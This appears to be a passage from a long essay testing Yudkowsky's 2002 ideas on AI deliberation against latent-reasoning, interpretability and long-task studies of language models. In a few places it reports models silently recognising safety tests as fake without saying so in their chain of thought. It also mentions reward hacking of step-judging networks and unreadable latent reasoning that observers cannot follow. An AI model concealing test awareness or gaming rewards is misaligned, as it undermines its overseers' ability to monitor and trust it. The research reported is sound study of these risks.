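$$e(x_1), \dots, e(x_n),\; h_n,\; h_{n+1},\; h_{n+2}.$$

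Each $h$ is the last layer's output at the previous position. After a fixed number of these "continuous thoughts", the model returns to words and writes its answer.

The model has to learn this in stages. It first trains on ordinary written chains of reasoning. The researchers then replace the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on. The training rewards the model only for predicting the remaining text, so a continuous thought doesn't have to encode the step it replaced, as long as it helps predict that text.

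Hao's group tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using three sets of problems. GSM8K contains school math problems. ProntoQA and ProsQA contain logic puzzles about made-up categories, and ProsQA has more lines of reasoning that don't lead to the answer.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
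| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Same stages, with blank "pause" tokens as thoughts | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |

On GSM8K, Coconut achieved two-thirds of the improvement of a written chain while generating about 8 tokens instead of 25. Blank tokens did considerably worse, so the continuous thoughts evidently helped.

On ProsQA, Coconut beat written chains of thought by almost 20 points, but blank tokens did nearly as well after the same staged training. Most of the gain must therefore come from the training, and the researchers accept that these puzzles may not require extra computation.

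The paper also suggests that continuous thoughts let the model keep several routes open and drop the poor ones later. In one puzzle, the model had to choose among four categories to which "Alex" belonged. After one continuous thought, it gave "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which could be reached only through a different first choice, "grimpus", so it had apparently kept that route open. A model that writes out its reasoning commits to one word at a time. Keeping several routes open is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of competing suggestions, but the success of the blank tokens makes it doubtful that such a search explains the scores.

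Looped or recurrent-depth transformers instead run the same block of layers several times before they produce a token. A block of 10 layers that runs 20 times provides 200 layers of sequential computation with the weights of only 10, though every pass still takes computing time. Coconut is slower to train than a model that learns from written reasoning, because each continuous thought depends on the one before and the computer can't process them all at once the way it processes the words of a written example.

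Latent reasoning remained experimental in 2026. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a January survey, calls it an "emerging frontier". It also reports a proof that high certainty lets a latent reasoner carry out steps precisely but makes it harder for it to explore alternatives. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied Coconut and a similar method, CODI, on models with at most about 4 billion weights. In June, researchers were still trying to close the gap between latent and explicit reasoning (*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, 2026).

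An observer also can no longer read the chain of thought. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) points out that continuous thoughts have no inherent meaning as text, which both makes them efficient and raises the safety concern. Yudkowsky's programmers would again need a translator to follow the AI's reasoning.

### Words that the model never writes

Ordinary language models also do some silent reasoning, and researchers now have a rough way to translate it into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked inside Claude models for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does.

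Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the network's activity at one layer affects what the model is likely to say, now or later. If $h_\ell$ is the activity at layer $\ell$, they calculate

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

over many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying the activity by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that describe the activity. Averaging over many texts matters because it picks out what an activity pattern generally disposes the model to say, and not just its effect in one sentence.

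Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. It never writes "spider", but the lens shows that word in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with one unwritten step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

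A model can work through several steps in a row without writing them down. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5. A model can even do this while writing about something else. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 without writing it out while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then "seven", though the output contained only the sentence about the painting.

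The lens can only find words, because it scores tokens, so finding some is unsurprising. In a more informative test, the researchers identified the network's pattern for an unspoken step without using the lens, then divided it into a part that the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers prevented it from acting through the readable part. So the silent steps do seem to depend on representations tied to words.

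These words can be in a different language from the conversation. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered in Chinese, but the lens first showed the English word "big". Replacing the English patterns with those for "long" changed the answer to the Chinese character for "long".

Much of what a model does bypasses this system. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Suppressing the strongest word patterns barely affected simple classification and multiple-choice questions, but reduced accuracy on the questions with an unspoken step to near zero.

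In the same experiment, with the patterns suppressed, the model did much better on GSM8K when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers think the written text held the intermediate results instead. Silent reasoning also has to finish within the network's fixed number of layers, so anything longer has to be written out. The written steps are useful in the way Yudkowsky thought the inner voice might be, as an aid to memory.

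The lens can translate only concepts that have a single token as their name. It also gives an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any sign of how they are connected. Grammar supplies those connections, and Yudkowsky said a wordless design would have to represent them in some other way. Gurnee's group suspects that models do represent them, but hasn't yet found out how.

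Even so, the lens can reveal things that a chain leaves out. In some safety tests, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test without mentioning it in the chain. The researchers recommend the lens as an additional check, but say they don't claim it would reveal every dangerous plan. Written chains may not stay readable either. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't encourage readability, and R1-Zero's chains mixed English and Chinese.

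### Possible, but in the opposite order

The evidence fits Yudkowsky's claim about what is possible better than his guess about order. Claude can take a few steps without writing them, and Coconut replaced whole written chains of reasoning with lists of numbers and lost a moderate amount of accuracy. Neither system needed a grammatical sentence for every thought. The evidence also supports his proviso, because a model that stops writing has to keep its intermediate results somewhere else.

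But neither system is the mind he envisioned, which would deliberate first and learn to talk later. Claude's silent steps use patterns tied to words it learned from text. Coconut and CODI both started from a language model and learned from written chains of reasoning. CODI trains a model to match the internal activity of another that writes its steps. When Hao and colleagues left out the stages with written steps and trained Coconut to reach the answer directly, it scored 14.4 per cent on GSM8K, slightly below the model without continuous thoughts.

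This doesn't prove that language has to come first. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a better training method might let a model discover latent reasoning from answers alone. Yudkowsky wrote only that language "need not be implemented immediately", and the success of systems that began with language can't refute that. Their success does count against his expectation that conversation might arrive late, as an ordinary skill added to a mind that could already think. Text turned out to be the source of examples of thinking that was easiest to get, and nobody has yet built a comparable reasoner without it.

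## Did deliberation need senses and concepts to be built first?

Yudkowsky held that a machine needs senses, and concepts formed from sensory input, before it can have real thoughts. He also held that deliberation has to grow out of those thoughts, so a programmer can't simply write it as a procedure. R1's base model learned from text alone, so according to his theory it should not have been able to reason. His claim about deliberation has held up much better than his claim about senses.

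### The case against skipping levels

Yudkowsky compared the mind to a body, which stops working entirely if you remove the heart. He thought the senses were similarly essential to reasoning, even reasoning about things nobody is looking at.

If two cars are driving from A to B and the red one overtakes the blue one, anyone can tell that the red car is now closer to B. A classical AI program would need a stored rule to conclude this, and many more rules for cars that stop, turn back or take another road. A person can picture the road and see the answer, because the imagined cars move as real ones would.

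Yudkowsky's simplest argument for senses is that researchers had tried to build intelligence without them and failed. He admits that this proves too little, since they had also failed to build intelligence without legs. The argument depends on what senses do inside the mind. Something simpler might do the same job, but he says in an endnote that he can't think of a plausible substitute.

An AI's senses did not have to be human. For an early AI, he suggested a sense for simulated billiard balls, for a Go board of 100 by 100 points, or for computer code. A sense needs to pick out what stays the same when appearances change. Human colour vision, for example, has only three kinds of receptor, while the way natural surfaces reflect light varies along five to seven dimensions, so some different surfaces look identical. But natural daylight varies in only three main ways, and three kinds of receptor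 are just enough to correct for that, so an apple looks red both at noon and at sunset.

Yudkowsky called semantic nets "poisonous to AI research" because they leave all of this out. A semantic net stores knowledge as links between labels, such as a link from "hamburger" to "food". He argued that if someone replaced every label with a random code, nobody could work out whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair". He borrowed the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's comparison to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary.

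### What a network can learn from a table of sums

Yudkowsky makes the same point about arithmetic with an analogy to engineers who store every sum in a table. He imagines volunteers typing in sums over the internet, philosophers debating how "thirty-seven" gets its meaning, and futurists blaming slow computers. All of them are missing the lower level of bits.

He told the story again in *Artificial Addition* (Yudkowsky, 2007), where experts enter the table by hand. One proposal he mocks is to train a neural network to do arithmetic without anyone understanding how it does it.

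In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues did this with a small transformer, which they trained to add on a clock with 113 hours, where the count returns to zero after 112. There are $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible sums, and the network was trained on 30 per cent of them. Each number was an arbitrary label, so the input didn't show that 37 comes after 36. At first the network memorised the training sums and failed on the rest. After much more training, it got nearly all of the unseen sums right.

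The researchers then worked out what it had learned, which was to treat numbers as angles. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, so the answer is 2. The network combined the angles for numbers $a$ and $b$ using the identity

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

where $w$ sets the size of the angle for each hour. It did this for several values of $w$ at once, then chose the answer that fitted them all.

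The designers had not built the lower level, but the model developed one during training. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this, conceding that a table of sums contains real regularities from which even a Martian could work out that it was about addition. But he thought that semantic nets leave out several levels and give a learner nothing from which to infer them. The clock experiment therefore weakens the analogy but doesn't settle whether a machine can learn what words mean.

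*The world where LLMs are possible*, a forum post, says that Yudkowsky's essay "aged not so well" now that language models exist. It points out that the essay ridiculed the hope of getting real addition by storing enough facts. A commenter on the post suggests that intelligence may still have a compact core, as addition does, and that language may have developed from it. If so, working back to the core from a lot of language might be easier than building it from scratch. The clock network did something like this when it was trained on sums produced by addition and recovered a way of adding from them.

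### From arbitrary labels to concepts

Before training, the tokens in a language model's vocabulary are as arbitrary as G0025. The network initially represents each one with random numbers, and consistently renaming them all before training would make no difference to what it learns. Yet the trained model can correctly state that people eat hamburgers and sit on chairs.

A language model differs from a semantic net mainly in how much material it draws on. A programmer might give "hamburger" a dozen links, while the word appears in an enormous number of sentences in the training text, about meals, prices, smells and stains. In Harnad's comparison, the learner has a whole library instead of a dictionary.

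On the simplest reading, the claim about senses failed, because R1 learned from text and solved most of the problems on a difficult mathematics competition. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI could reach intelligence by a different route from evolution's, provided nobody lowered the standard for the result. Solving new competition problems is a reasonably high standard, so he could not easily cite R1's method as a reason to dismiss its success.

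A defender of the theory could reply that training built the missing levels by itself. In the 2002 paper, a concept can both recognise something in mental imagery and change that imagery. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they strengthened the pattern far beyond its normal range, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The same pattern therefore both recognised the bridge and put it into the output. Nobody had designed the pattern, though the model had learned from images as well as text.

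Kenneth Li and colleagues found something similar in 2022 without images. They trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. It learned to produce legal moves, and a probe could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When the researchers changed this internal board, the network mostly chose moves that were legal in the new position. It was using a model of the board much as a person uses an imagined road, although Othello is a small domain with exact rules.

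Even for colour, a model can learn from text some of the structure that Yudkowsky thought came from seeing. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared text-trained models' representations of colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look to people. The two matched to a significant degree, though more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. This is possible because sighted people write about colours in ways that reflect how the colours look.

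These results support the idea that reasoning relies on concept-like building blocks, but count against the idea that programmers must first build the senses from which a machine forms those blocks. Yudkowsky expected people to hand-code the layers that detect features in sensory input, but the developers of language models supplied a general architecture, and training produced the features.

The original claim that minds need senses rules out almost nothing if any input counts as a sense once a network has learned useful features from it. Someone could defend the claim on those terms by calling text a sense, since a language model does pick out what stays the same when the wording, or even the language, changes.

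### Would eyes have helped?

Senses might make learning easier even if a machine can do without them. In 2024 Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues compared models that learned words from text alone with models that also saw matching pictures. The pictures helped almost only when the models had little text, and richer text sometimes cancelled the benefit.

People are much more like the models trained on little text. By a common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. R1's base model trained on over a hundred thousand times as many tokens. Seeing and touching things may be a large part of why people need so much less language. So Yudkowsky may have been right that senses are a good foundation for concepts, but wrong that a builder had no practical alternative.

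Reasoning in pictures can also work better than reasoning in text for some tasks. In 2025 Yi Xu and colleagues trained a vision model to plan routes through mazes and other small grid worlds by generating an image for each step, without using any words. They trained it with reinforcement learning similar to R1's, and it planned better than the models that reasoned in text. But the researchers chose these tasks because they suit pictures, so the result doesn't show that visual training would improve reasoning about algebra or law.

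### A simple method and a complicated result

Yudkowsky's attack on "physics envy" was partly about how researchers worked. "Simplicity is the grail of physics, not AI", he wrote. He complained that project after project had tested a single idea as the key to intelligence and then abandoned it. Almost nobody reused the self-modifying rules of thumb from Lenat's EURISKO, even as a tool for tuning other programs.

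He counted neural networks among the simple tools that had spread because they worked on their own. He thought that, given enough computing power, they could learn any problem where small changes led gradually towards a solution. In his view, this made them widely applicable but not generally intelligent.

Training a reasoning model relies on next-token prediction and reinforcement learning, and most of the network consists of the same kind of layer repeated dozens of times. This simple setup produces a complex network, in which different parts learn to do quite different jobs.

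So a simple method produced a complicated machine. This should not have seemed impossible to Yudkowsky, since he accepted that evolution had done the same. He also explained why neural networks are easier to improve gradually than ordinary software. A small change to a network usually makes it only slightly worse, while changing a single bit of a program can crash it. His view that intelligence has many specialised parts has held up better than his view that designers must work out what those parts are.

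### Programming deliberation from above

Yudkowsky also claimed that deliberation "must emerge from thoughts". He thought good programmers were especially at risk of getting this wrong, because their job is to turn their own solutions into code. If they did the same with deliberation, the program would follow their method and be unable to depart from it. Yudkowsky thought the most important skill for an AI developer was "knowing what not to program".

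He thought that deliberation does have structure of its own, such as breaking a problem into parts and coming back to an unsolved question, but that these patterns should arise from how thoughts prompt other thoughts. In his view, even a program with humanlike thoughts would have problems if a fixed procedure controlled their order. R1-Zero fits this claim fairly well. Nobody wrote a procedure for when it should check its work or change its approach, and it did both in the same text as the rest of its reasoning.

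DeepSeek also tried more structured methods, and its original report on R1 describes two that did not succeed. One was to reward each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. This should make it clearer which steps deserve credit, but DeepSeek found three problems:

- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is right. Automatic judgements were not reliable enough, and human judgements take too much work.
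- A network that judges the steps invites reward hacking, and retraining it to prevent this makes the whole process more complicated.

The other method was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had used it successfully. DeepSeek divided solutions into steps, searched among them using a second network that estimated how promising each partial solution was, and planned to train both networks on the results.

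Text has far more possible continuations than a board game. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so there are roughly $35^5 \approx 53$ million sequences of five moves. R1's vocabulary has about 129,000 tokens, which allows

$$129{,}000^5 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

sequences of five tokens. Most of these are nonsense, but plenty of sensible ones remain. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could explore from each point, but this sometimes trapped it among mediocre solutions. The second network was also hard to train, and the search could be only as good as its judgements.

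These failures support Yudkowsky less than they may seem to. He expected programmed deliberation to be rigid, while DeepSeek's main difficulties were the size of the search and the quality of the judgements. DeepSeek also said that its experience did not rule out either method. It thought step-by-step rewards could still help rank finished answers, and that tree search could improve a model's answers after training.

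A hand-built search can certainly help a model that doesn't search well by itself. Shunyu Yao and colleagues showed this in 2023 with the Tree of Thoughts framework. They tested it with GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, for instance, one can take

$$13 - 9 = 4, \qquad 10 - 4 = 6, \qquad 4 \times 6 = 24.$$

At each step, GPT-4 proposed several calculations and judged whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. An outside program kept the five best options and asked the model to continue from those. This method solved 74 per cent of 100 hard games, compared with 4 per cent when GPT-4 wrote a single chain of thought. Even when it wrote 100 separate chains for each game, at least one was correct in only 49 per cent of games.

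Tree of Thoughts is close to the arrangement that Yudkowsky warned about, because the model supplies the thoughts and a program decides what to do with them. The researchers had to decide what counted as a step, how many options to keep and how the model should judge them, and they made different choices for other tasks. A reasoning model can learn to make some of these decisions itself. The small Qwen model that Gandhi's group trained on Countdown, a similar game, searched within its own chain of thought. These results suggest that developers don't need to program the search if training can teach the model to do it, though they don't show that programmed search is useless.

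### Is simulated reasoning enough?

Kempt and Lavie count simulated reasoning as real because they define reasoning broadly, as the ability to solve problems or produce new information. A model might solve problems by simulated reasoning and still lack something that reasoning requires. But Kempt and Lavie point out that people often learn by copying others, and that they follow useful rules of thumb without understanding the principles behind them. Much everyday judgement also comes from experience instead of explicit argument. They think it would be odd to demand more of a machine than most people manage most of the time.

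They accept that reasoning models lack common sense, an understanding of causes, and grounding, meaning a connection between words and experience of the world. A model can therefore confuse two cases that are worded alike but differ in substance. In a well-known riddle (not their example), a boy's father has just died, and a surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. When people changed the riddle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, some language models still answered "his mother".

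Yudkowsky warned that this kind of fault could arise when programmers hand an AI a finished piece of knowledge, because the AI may lack everything it would have had to learn first to discover that knowledge itself. The text used to train a language model contains many finished conclusions, but it also contains many of the observations and arguments behind them, so the model's knowledge is less isolated than a list of hand-entered facts.

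Others think the gap is much deeper. Kempt and Lavie explain that Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg distinguish computation, which turns inputs into outputs, from human reasoning, which starts from theories about causes. Felin and Holweg's main example is human flight. Around 1900, most evidence suggested that heavier-than-air flight was impractical, but the Wright brothers had a theory about how to achieve it and tested that theory with experiments. Felin and Holweg argue that a system that had only absorbed the existing evidence would have reached the same conclusion as the sceptics.

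This is a good objection to treating prediction from text as the whole of reasoning, but some of the claims that Kempt and Lavie report are too strong. One is that language models have no internal map of the world, but the Othello network had at least a map of its board. Another is that language models can't do strict deduction, but they have written mathematical proofs that a proof-checking program accepted. Iris van Rooij and colleagues offer a mathematical proof that building humanlike cognition by such methods is intractable, meaning the computing needed grows impossibly fast. Even if the proof is right, it doesn't rule out a machine that reasons well in some other way.

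Kempt and Lavie's argument is philosophical and depends heavily on their broad definition of reasoning. Someone who thinks reasoning requires understanding can reject that definition and still accept every fact about what the models do. But Yudkowsky's claim was about what a builder needs to get certain abilities, so a model that has those abilities without built-in senses is evidence against it, whichever definition of reasoning one prefers.

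### What Yudkowsky came to think

By 2008 Yudkowsky was criticizing the paper for a different reason. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote that he had been describing how human intelligence evolved, "though at the time, I thought I was writing about AI". Emil Gilliam, who read the draft, had asked whether the proposed AI was too much like a human mind. Yudkowsky had replied that a completely alien design would probably be too difficult to build, because its engineers could not understand it.

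He now thought this was an excuse. He wrote that someone who doesn't understand flight assumes a flying machine needs feathers, while someone who does can build one in many shapes. He had also come to think of intelligence as a kind of optimisation process, which steers the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes. This definition doesn't mention senses, concepts or levels, so it leaves open how to build such a process.

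But in 2008 he still expected understanding to come first. In another essay that year, he complained that people were still presenting neural networks as a revolutionary idea, even though the networks had failed to produce real AI for 30 years. He added that this record alone didn't prove much. In his 2023 TED talk, he warned about the dangers of AI systems that consist of "giant, inscrutable matrices" of numbers. He said that developers adjust the numbers until the system performs better, and that nobody understands how it works. Engineers had built minds they did not understand, which he had told Gilliam was probably too difficult.

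His defenders say he never denied that neural networks could work. They say he mainly objected that nobody could inspect such a network well enough to trust it with great power, and that his mistake was expecting progress to take much longer. They also point out that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, does most of the building and needs vast amounts of data and computing power. This fits a weaker version of his claim, that building a mind without understanding it is inefficient. It doesn't support the stronger version in *Artificial Addition*, which treated a network that nobody understood as a way of avoiding the problem.

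## Did machine deliberation bring the advantages expected in 2002?

Engineers built reasoning machines without first understanding how to build one, but they did not necessarily get all the advantages Yudkowsky hoped for. In 2002 he listed the strengths of ordinary programs, such as speed and immunity to boredom, separately from the advantages an AI would probably have over people.

He warned readers not to assume that the first list would carry over. He wrote that a real AI "consumes computing power but is not a computer". For reasoning models, this warning has held up better than almost anything else in the paper.

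### Faster steps and longer thinking

Yudkowsky expected an AI to use up much of a chip's speed imitating the brain's parallelism, but thought routine deliberation might still run orders of magnitude faster than a person's. Suppose a model with 60 layers writes 100 tokens per second. It then completes

$$60 \times 100 = 6{,}000$$

layers of computation in sequence every second, or 30 times his limit of 200 signals for neurons. Its output comes to perhaps 75 words per second, and people speak two or three. On speed alone, he was about right.

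Speed is only useful if more thinking leads to better results. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no insight. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, then a list of words whose numbers the models had to add up. When large models such as DeepSeek-V3 had to answer directly, they couldn't reliably handle more than six words. R1, the reasoning model built on the same base, handled over 100.

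On practical tasks the benefit sometimes levels off. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long office-style computer workflows, GPT-5.5 scored about 49.5 per cent using some 37,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.2 per cent using about 225,000, roughly six times as many. Because the models differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking longer. The scores also give credit for partly finished work, and Claude's Opus models were better at turning partial progress into finished tasks.

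Elsewhere, performance showed no sign of levelling off. *Odysseys* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 hard tasks on the web and raised its limit on actions. Its success rate was 44.5 per cent at 100 actions, 59.5 at 150 and 76.5 at 200, so the second increase helped slightly more than the first. An action on the web can bring in new information, which rereading one's own reasoning can't. But in one attempt to plan a birthday weekend, the agent spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates and never wrote the plan.

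### The Tower of Hanoi

The sharpest dispute about long tasks concerns a children's puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player first has to move all the others out of the way, and then has to move them all back on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the smallest number of moves for $n$ disks, then

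$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1.$$

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three disks, 255 with eight and 1,048,575 with twenty. A few lines of code can print any of these solutions without a mistake.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) asked reasoning models to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without tools, and checked the moves with a simulator. They took 25 samples at each puzzle size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 up to 64,000 tokens. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight, and beyond that their accuracy fell to zero. Putting the correct procedure in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models have trouble following logical steps even when they don't have to find them.

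*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that the models were reaching their output token limit. (Lawsen says Claude Opus did most of the writing.) At about 10 tokens per move, twelve disks take some 41,000 tokens and thirteen take 82,000, so the limit would prevent a complete answer only from thirteen disks on, well above the point where the models failed. Lawsen accepted this but argued that models choose to stop early, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

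This explanation doesn't fit the failures. Shojaee and colleagues pointed out in a later version of their paper that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that stops early should produce a short list of correct moves, not a list with a mistake near the start.

Lawsen was right about a different puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the Apple team had counted these cases as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made the same criticism. The Apple team then dropped those cases. The models it tested had mostly failed at three pairs anyway, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

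### A collapse of reasoning, or many small slips?

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy again dropped abruptly past a certain difficulty, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. They argue that a system really following an algorithm would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop suggests brittle rules of thumb.

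But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi undercuts this argument. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the puzzle with probability $p^{2^n-1}$. Every extra disk roughly doubles the number of chances to slip. At 99.5 per cent per move:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
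| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

A system that always followed the right procedure but made a mistake in one of every 200 moves would therefore seem to collapse at about the same size as the models did.

A constant error rate isn't the whole story, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, and a constant rate gives no reason for that. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that the errors are connected. In their account, the attention mechanism draws on earlier tokens slightly inaccurately, these inaccuracies add up as the text gets longer, and a wrong token appears once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One, $r$, measures the noise, and the other counts the directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, it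 simplifies to

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $c$ is the length of the task. If accuracy is 99 per cent at length 10, it falls to 68 per cent at length 20 and 25 per cent at length 40. Independent slips would have left it at 96 per cent.

The two researchers tested the formula on R1 and two Gemini models, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, such as reversing a list. It fitted well in most cases but failed completely in one. They derived it from a series of simplifying assumptions, so a good fit doesn't prove that attention is the cause. Still, the fit shows that a sudden drop in accuracy is poor evidence of a sudden loss of reasoning.

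Sinha and colleagues found another way for errors to multiply. They gave models a record of earlier answers with mistakes planted in it. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the models made on the next turn, and larger models were no more resistant. This resembles the goal drift of agents that continued the pattern of their own past behaviour. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on didn't have this problem. They worked out each new turn without referring to their earlier answers.

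Thinking also let models complete much longer tasks. Sinha's group looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time.

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If the slips are independent, GPT-5's result means about one in every 9,750 steps. Few people could add 2,176 numbers in their heads that reliably, so the model probably does have some of the advantage over humans that Yudkowsky had in mind. By the standards of a pocket calculator, it is terrible. These are models from 2025, and small gains in reliability go a long way. The number of steps a model can complete half the time is

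$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p},$$

which gives 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9 and 6,931 at 99.99.

Longer jobs remained hard for agents in 2026. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20 to 24 per cent of the workflows that took less than 45 minutes, but no model completed more than 10 per cent of those that took 137 to 163 minutes. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) set agents 46 long tasks to carry out by typing commands. The best model, Grok 4.5, essentially completed 13, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 7. Many models made real progress on tasks they didn't finish. Longer workflows also demand more coordination and planning, so slips alone can't explain these results.

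### Many copies at once

Running several lines of thought together is easy for a model, since the same weights can produce any number of chains. It's harder to get much out of them. Voting on finished answers raised R1-Zero's score in mathematics, but Sinha's group found that it added little to the length of task a model could carry out. Suppose a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of a chain with no mistakes is

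$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

so there will rarely be even one correct answer to vote for.

Voting after every step works far better. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used it to solve the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system, MAKER, prompts a model for one move at a time. Each prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model outputs the next move and the new position. An ordinary program collects several outputs and accepts one when it is three votes ahead of any other. The program then sends a new prompt for the next move, so no prompt contains the whole history.

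If each reply is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case, a lead of $k$ votes picks the right move with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If one reply in 1,000 is wrong and $k = 3$, the vote selects a wrong move about once in a billion times, so the system has a 99.9 per cent chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Without voting, the chance would be about 1 in $10^{456}$. MAKER made no mistakes in the actual run.

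The formula also assumes that one reply's mistakes don't make another's more likely, but some positions were unusually difficult, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The program therefore threw away replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for short ones. On a step this simple, a long answer was a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

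MAKER's success is weaker evidence about deliberation than the paper's title might suggest. Researchers at Cognizant supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. GPT-4.1 mini, which is not a reasoning model, worked out each new position of the disks, but an ordinary program counted the votes and passed the winning position on to the next request. Much of the system's reliability on long tasks therefore came from the kind of software that Yudkowsky said was already reliable on them.

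He had thought an AI might use parallel threads to simulate different points of view, and that separate AIs might share thoughts and skills directly, in the form their minds stored them. MAKER's copies instead all do the same job and exchange a line of text. He also suggested that a project might never split its hardware among several minds, because one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. Sinha's group has some evidence relevant to whether one large mind beats several small ones. Larger models could carry out far more turns than smaller ones, and combining the outputs of parallel runs didn't reproduce that gain.

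### Between deliberate and automatic

Yudkowsky thought an AI could blend deliberate thought with automatic processing. A person can't easily move mental resources from one part of the brain to another, but an AI might run a simplified, uncreative line of thought at high speed, or write a program and make it part of its thinking. As an example, he imagined Kasparov connecting his brain to a computer and writing search trees that fed his intuitive sense of the chessboard.

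The second idea has worked out well. Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks, and they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens. Without a program, they would have had to write out 32,767 moves. He ran only a few trials, but the result is easy to believe because the method is so well known.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) makes a more careful comparison by testing two leading models on circuits of increasing depth, with and without the ability to run code. Both models' performance collapsed on the deep circuits when they couldn't run code, but their chance of getting each further step right stayed much more stable when they could.

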